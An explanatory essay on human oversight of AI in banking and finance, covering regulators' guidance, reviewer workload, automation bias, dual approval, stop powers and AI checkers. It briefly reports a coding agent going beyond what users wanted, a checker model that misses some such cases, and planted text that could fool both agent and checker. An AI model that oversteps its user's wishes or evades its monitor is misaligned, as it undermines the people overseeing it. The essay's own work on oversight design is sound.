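A human in the loop approves an AI system's actions, while a human on the loop observes them. Sheldon Mills, who led the Mills Review, expects firms to automate routine actions that are easy to reverse and to keep stronger controls on those that involve a lot of money or matter greatly to a customer. He warns that oversight weakens when reviewers have too much work, lack the right information or trust the model too readily. According to the review, firms will need to do more than state that someone is "in the loop". The law firm TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* advises firms to document what reviewers are supposed to do, what they see, when they can intervene, and how they record a challenge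 or escalate a case.

The FCA followed this on 19 October with *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision, its contact with firms and the trials it runs with them. LawFuel's *FCA Issues Guidance for Firms on Their Use of AI* (2026), which reproduces an analysis by Latham & Watkins, lists the main subjects as consumer protection, governance and accountability, and operational resilience. Latham & Watkins expects closer supervision, so it advises firms to compare each of their AI systems with the examples.

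Firms had asked for help applying the existing rules to AI, since the FCA does not plan to write AI-specific ones. But David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, argues in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the findings shed little light on what the regulator expects. He has a point, particularly about the senior managers regime, which requires executives to take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches. Respondents to the Mills Review wanted to know what those steps are when software acts alone.

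Singapore has gone further in writing down its expectations. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and the controls on individual systems a year later. The draft made boards and senior managers responsible for overseeing AI risk, and Fintech News Singapore reported before publication that the final version would cover AI agents. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the draft's controls on individual systems, alongside testing, fairness and cybersecurity. A small firm with a simple chatbot would need less human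 oversight than a bank whose software refuses loans.

MAS also worked with 24 banks, insurers and other companies on a toolkit for putting this into practice, including for agents (Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Partners Industry To Develop AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026)). In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for agents in all industries. It recommends human approval at defined checkpoints, such as before an agent does something irreversible, and regular checks that the approval still works. Few other regulators have asked for these regular checks.

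A working group of the Euro Banking Association, an industry body of almost 180 members (not the European Banking Authority, the EU regulator), studied AI agents in embedded finance, meaning financial services inside other companies' products. *EBA report says agentic AI is poised to supercharge embedded finance* (2026) calls for "human in command" checkpoints for critical decisions and explicit bounds on what an agent may decide. The uses examined include guiding new customers through identity checks and reconciling payments. An agent could, for instance, match incoming payments to invoices freely but need approval to write off the difference. The association leaves firms the hardest part, which is deciding which decisions are critical.

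Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, puts more weight on being able to interrupt a model. He wants companies to treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make a mistake or be compromised, and to ensure that an authorised person can always stop it mid-task (The Next Web, *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks*, 2026).

| Arrangement | Who proposes or requires it | For which decisions |
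|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | EU anti-money-laundering law | Accepting, refusing or dropping a customer |
| Approval above a limit | Mills Review, Euro Banking Association, Singapore's framework for agents | Large, critical or irreversible actions |
| Two-person approval | AI Act; many banks' own procedures | Remote biometric matches; large payments |
| Monitoring with a power to stop | AI Act; Nadella | High-risk systems; any advanced agent |
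| Review of samples | Mills Review, as part of the observer's role | Customer service and other high-volume work |
| A second AI system | AI developers | Agents' actions, before they take effect |
| A named senior manager | UK senior managers regime; MAS, for boards and management | Everything the firm does |

Regulation Tomorrow reports that, in the FCA's work on cyber resilience, firms described combining limits on a model's permissions with human approval for higher-risk actions.

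### How many reviewers would it take?

The bank in the earlier fraud example gets 10,890 alerts a day, of which 900 are real. If a person spends ten minutes on each alert, a day's alerts take 1,815 hours to review, or about 259 reviewers working seven hours each. To cover weekends, with everyone working five days a week, the bank needs about 363 people, not counting holiday cover.

With fewer people, something has to give. If the bank still insists on a human decision for every alert, it is the time per case:

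| Reviewers on duty | Time per alert | Alerts per person per day |
|---|---|---|
| 259 | 10 minutes | 42 |
| 130 | 5 minutes | 84 |
| 52 | 2 minutes | 209 |
| 26 | 1 minute | 419 |

In the sample audit record, the analyst who held the £900 invoice payment took twelve minutes because she phoned the business owner. With one minute, she would only have had time to read the score, glance at the payee and click. In all four rows of the table, the bank could claim that a person reviews every alert.

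The 26 reviewers could instead spend ten minutes on each of 1,092 alerts, about a tenth of the total, and leave the rest to software. This is usually better if the bank picks the right tenth. The best alerts to review are those where a mistake would do serious harm and a phone call could settle the matter.

Human review can also lose the bank money. Suppose a reviewer costs £200 a day, each flagged payment is worth £400, and declining an honest one costs the bank £8, as in the earlier example. If the software would otherwise decline all 10,890 payments, reviewers who made no mistakes would approve the 9,990 honest ones, saving £79,920 a day for £51,800 in wages. But if they also approved one in ten of the fraudulent payments, the bank would lose another £36,000 a day, and the reviewers would cost more than they saved.

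Now suppose the software freezes accounts, and each mistaken freeze does £400 of harm. The same reviewers prevent almost £4 million of harm a day, so they are worth employing even if they make many mistakes. But that figure includes customers' losses, and an executive who counts only the bank's own costs may conclude that reviewing freezes is a waste of money too.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

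In the most relevant experiment for lenders, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's research centre, had 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany make lending and hiring decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some got a system that discriminated by gender, and others got one designed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that staff need guidance on when to override a recommendation. The applicants were fictional, so real lenders might take more care, but they would also be busier.

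Training people to use AI doesn't reliably protect them from its errors. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the doctors whose advice was correct. The trial was small and medical, but these doctors had far more training in using AI than most fraud analysts get.

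For identity checks, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to judge how similar two faces were, after telling some of them that a computer or a person had already declared the pair a match or a mismatch. The label from either source moved their ratings by a full step on the response scale. It did not make them worse at telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, but they needed less evidence to agree with the label than to contradict it. Hiding the label until they had answered would have helped, but telling them to concentrate harder would not have helped much.

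Security analysts have a related problem with false alarms. Layman and Roden (2023) had two groups of participants sort simulated alerts from an intrusion detection system. Half the alerts were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other. The second group took 40% longer, and the share of their "real attack" verdicts that were correct was 47% lower, but they did not miss significantly more of the real attacks. This only partly fits the usual account of alert fatigue, in which exhausted analysts dismiss every alert. However, the participants did one short session, so the study did not test the effects of a year of night shifts.

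People are more likely to miss what they are looking for when it is rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018) gave participants 300 emails to process, some of which contained attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the emails than when they made up 5% or 20%. So as an AI system improves and its mistakes become rarer, the person checking it becomes more likely to miss each one.

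Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of its permission requests. This suggests that each prompt adds little information for the user, though the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. Anthropic gave approval fatigue as a reason for automating many of the decisions.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, the pair did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The pair beat the person alone when the person was the better judge, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, so adding a reviewer to a strong model may lower its accuracy. In most such experiments, though, the person and the AI judge the same information. A bank's reviewer can call the customer and learn something the model could not have known,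 and these studies provide little evidence of how much that helps.

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a system called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment claims. The state later reviewed about 40,000 fraud findings that the system had made alone and found that 85% were wrong. Of about 22,600 findings with some human involvement, 44% were wrong, which still meant about 10,000 false accusations. The two groups may have contained different kinds of claims, so human involvement did not necessarily halve the error rate.

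### Two approvers, a stop button or a second AI

Banks have long relied on a second person to approve large payments. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send lenders $7.8 million in interest on a loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, but sent them about $894 million. All three people who approved the payment believed that ticking one box in the software would keep the principal from going out, when it required three. The *Financial Times* reported that in April 2024 Citigroup credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. Two employees missed the mistake. A third caught it an hour and a half after the bank had processed the transaction, and no money left the bank.

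A second approver helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes from the first. If each of two people misses 10% of bad payments and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 1%. If the second also misses half of the bad payments the first one misses, together they miss 5%. At Citibank, all three approvers shared the same wrong belief about the software, so the third approval added almost no protection.

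That also suggests pairing people with something that makes different mistakes. Phillips and colleagues (2018) tested forensic face examiners and face recognition algorithms on difficult pairs of photos. Combining one examiner's judgement with the best algorithm's was more accurate than combining two examiners' judgements. The examiner and the algorithm judged the photos independently, unlike an employee who is asked to confirm an algorithm's verdict.

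The power to stop a system helps only if someone notices the problem in time and knows what to stop. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the American trading firm Knight Capital flooded the stock market with orders, and the firm lost over $460 million in 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails that referred to an error before the market opened, but these weren't set up as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. When staff reacted, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the losses worse.

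Knight Capital's staff had the authority to stop trading at any time, as Nadella would want people to have over AI agents. They lacked a prominent alarm, a rehearsed procedure and an automatic limit. A cap on total orders would have reduced the firm's losses far more than any human response could have. The same applies to a cap on payments for an agent that sends one every second.

A second AI system can keep up with the first without the lapses in attention that affect human reviewers, but it can share the first system's blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Buying the checker from a different supplier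 therefore gives less independence than it appears to.

Anthropic tested its own checker on 52 real cases in which its coding agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The checker missed 17% of them but wrongly blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so it is a useful filter for a company whose employees would otherwise approve nearly everything. It misses far too much to be the only safeguard for payments. An attacker may also fool both the agent and the checker with the same planted text, but that text would not get past a fixed limit outside the models.

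### Samples and senior managers

Reviewing a sample of decisions afterwards makes much better use of people's time. A bank whose software makes 10,000 decisions a day can have staff examine 50 of them properly in about eight hours. If an update makes the software get 2% of decisions wrong, the chance that a day's sample includes at least one bad decision is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. After three days the chance is about 95%, but by then the software has made some 600 mistakes. The bank can apologise for wrongly declining card payments, but any money it has transferred to criminals is gone.

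Sampling is therefore a good way to oversee decisions the firm can reverse, and a way to learn about those it can't. It works only if the reviewers don't know what the software decided, or at least record their own view before finding out. Otherwise they are subject to the same bias as the reviewers who handle the queue.

The senior managers regime works differently because it holds individual executives responsible. After the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system in 2018, many of them could not use their accounts for days. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure the supplier was ready and had relied too much on the supplier's assurances. An executive who buys a fraud-detection agent and accepts the vendor's test results is in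 much the same position.

No firm told the Mills Review that this model of accountability should change. Mills sees personal liability as a check on firms that would otherwise treat fines as a cost of growing quickly. But no good study has measured whether naming a manager leads to fewer bad automated decisions. The regime may also encourage defensive habits, such as adding approval steps that protect executives without helping customers.

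### Is approving each case a formality?

Some scholars and practitioners doubt that case-by-case approval works. Ben Green (2022) examined 41 government policies that require people to oversee algorithms, and found little evidence that people can do what the policies expect of them. He argues that such policies do harm by making faulty systems look acceptable, and wants institutions to prove that a system is suitable, and that people can oversee it, before they adopt it. NIST specialists similarly warn that constant requests train people to click "allow". On this view, people should decide what the software may do, set its limits, test it and check what happened to the customers, because those jobs suit them better than approving decisions one by one.

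One argument for keeping a person in some decisions, even if the person is no more accurate, is that a person can treat each case on its merits. Reuben Binns (2022) defends human judgement on this ground in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*. A model groups people who look similar in the data, and cannot consider a fact that nobody thought to record. For example, a bank might close accounts when customers don't answer three requests for documents. If one customer didn't answer because she was in a coma, closing her account would follow the rule but be unfair. An employee could make an exception.

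Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) give another reason that doesn't depend on the quality of the decision. They think that in a democracy the people who judge others should themselves be liable to judgement. Unlike software, a bank clerk knows what it would mean to lose her own account. The argument is strongest for courts and the state, but it has some force for banks too, because a person without an account can struggle to get wages or rent a flat.

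Both sides have a point, but they mostly have different decisions in mind. Declining a £60 card payment doesn't call for mercy. The case for involving a person is much stronger when the decision is to close an account, refuse a loan or report someone to the police. Even then, a clerk who approves 400 account closures an hour can't show mercy, because she never finds out about circumstances such as a customer being in a coma. Discretion also leaves room for prejudice. In Gaudeul's experiment, people's own biases affected their choices even when the AI was fair.

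If a bank can quickly reverse an automated decision, it is probably better for a human reviewer to hear objections afterwards, with the power to waive the rule, than to check every decision beforehand. The bank can then spend an hour on the case of a customer in hospital instead of ten seconds on every customer's. However, the customers who most need an exception may be the least able to ask for one. A person must review the decision before it takes effect if the harm would be immediate or if secrecy rules prevent the customer from finding out about it.

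A bank could also require an employee's approval only for actions that seriously harm the customer, and let software release payments, restore accounts and accept documents alone, within limits. This reduces the workload and leaves employees the cases where judgement matters most. It would not satisfy EU anti-money-laundering law for decisions to accept customers.

Making a person answerable for an automated system can leave her with the blame for a system she could barely control. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position. The reviewer with one minute per alert is clearly at risk of becoming one. It is fairer to hold the reviewer responsible only for what she had time to check, and the manager who set the staffing level responsible for the rest.

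### What makes a review worth having?

Reviewers first need **time and information**, because no other oversight measure works without them. They need enough time to look beyond the model's score and a way to get evidence the model did not have. This conclusion rests more on arithmetic than on experiments, since few studies have varied how long professional reviewers get per case and measured their errors.

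Explanations of a model's output help less than suppliers suggest. Amarasinghe and colleagues (2024) tested several explanation methods with professional fraud analysts in conditions close to their real work, and found no evidence that any method improved the analysts' decisions. An earlier study of the same task found benefits, but under less realistic conditions.

There is better evidence for asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI system's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in an experiment with 199 people that this and similar techniques reduced overreliance on wrong advice, compared with only adding an explanation. Participants liked these versions least, so a manager who judges a new screen by staff ratings might well remove the feature that reduces overreliance.

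**Authority to overrule** the software has to exist in practice as well as in written policy. If an analyst is reprimanded for releasing one fraud but hears nothing about the hundred honest customers she blocked, she will learn to agree with the software. The evidence for this comes mainly from interviews, such as those in the European Commission study, but the claim is plausible enough that a firm should check how it rewards its reviewers before it blames their judgement.

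**Override rates** are easy to measure but hard to interpret. If reviewers change only 1% of a model's decisions, they may be inattentive, or the model may be very accurate. A firm can tell which only if it knows how often the model is wrong. Of the bank's 10,890 alerts, for example, 92% are false, so reviewers who uphold nearly all of them must be missing most of the errors.

A firm can measure its reviewers' accuracy with **planted test cases**, slipping cases with known answers into the queue and counting how many the reviewers get right. Airport security has done this for decades by projecting images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. This gives screeners practice as well as a score, and it makes targets less rare. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when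 only 1% did. In later experiments, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced the misses.

A bank could plant 50 cases a month in which the software's proposal is wrong. If the team catches 40, its true detection rate is probably between 66% and 90%. That range is wide, but the test would still expose a team that catches almost nothing. The cases must look real, or staff will learn to spot them. The bank also needs a safe way to withdraw them before anyone freezes a real account or reports an invented customer to the authorities.

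The evidence on what makes a review effective is uneven. Experiments in several fields have found that people follow wrong advice and miss rare errors, and these are among the best-supported findings on human oversight. The evidence for hiding the machine's answer and planting test cases is good but comes mostly from laboratories and airports. Approval limits, stop buttons and senior managers are supported by case histories and sensible arguments but hardly any controlled tests. Banks and security teams could run many of those tests themselves, for example by giving one group of reviewers twice as long as another and comparing how many planted errors each group finds.
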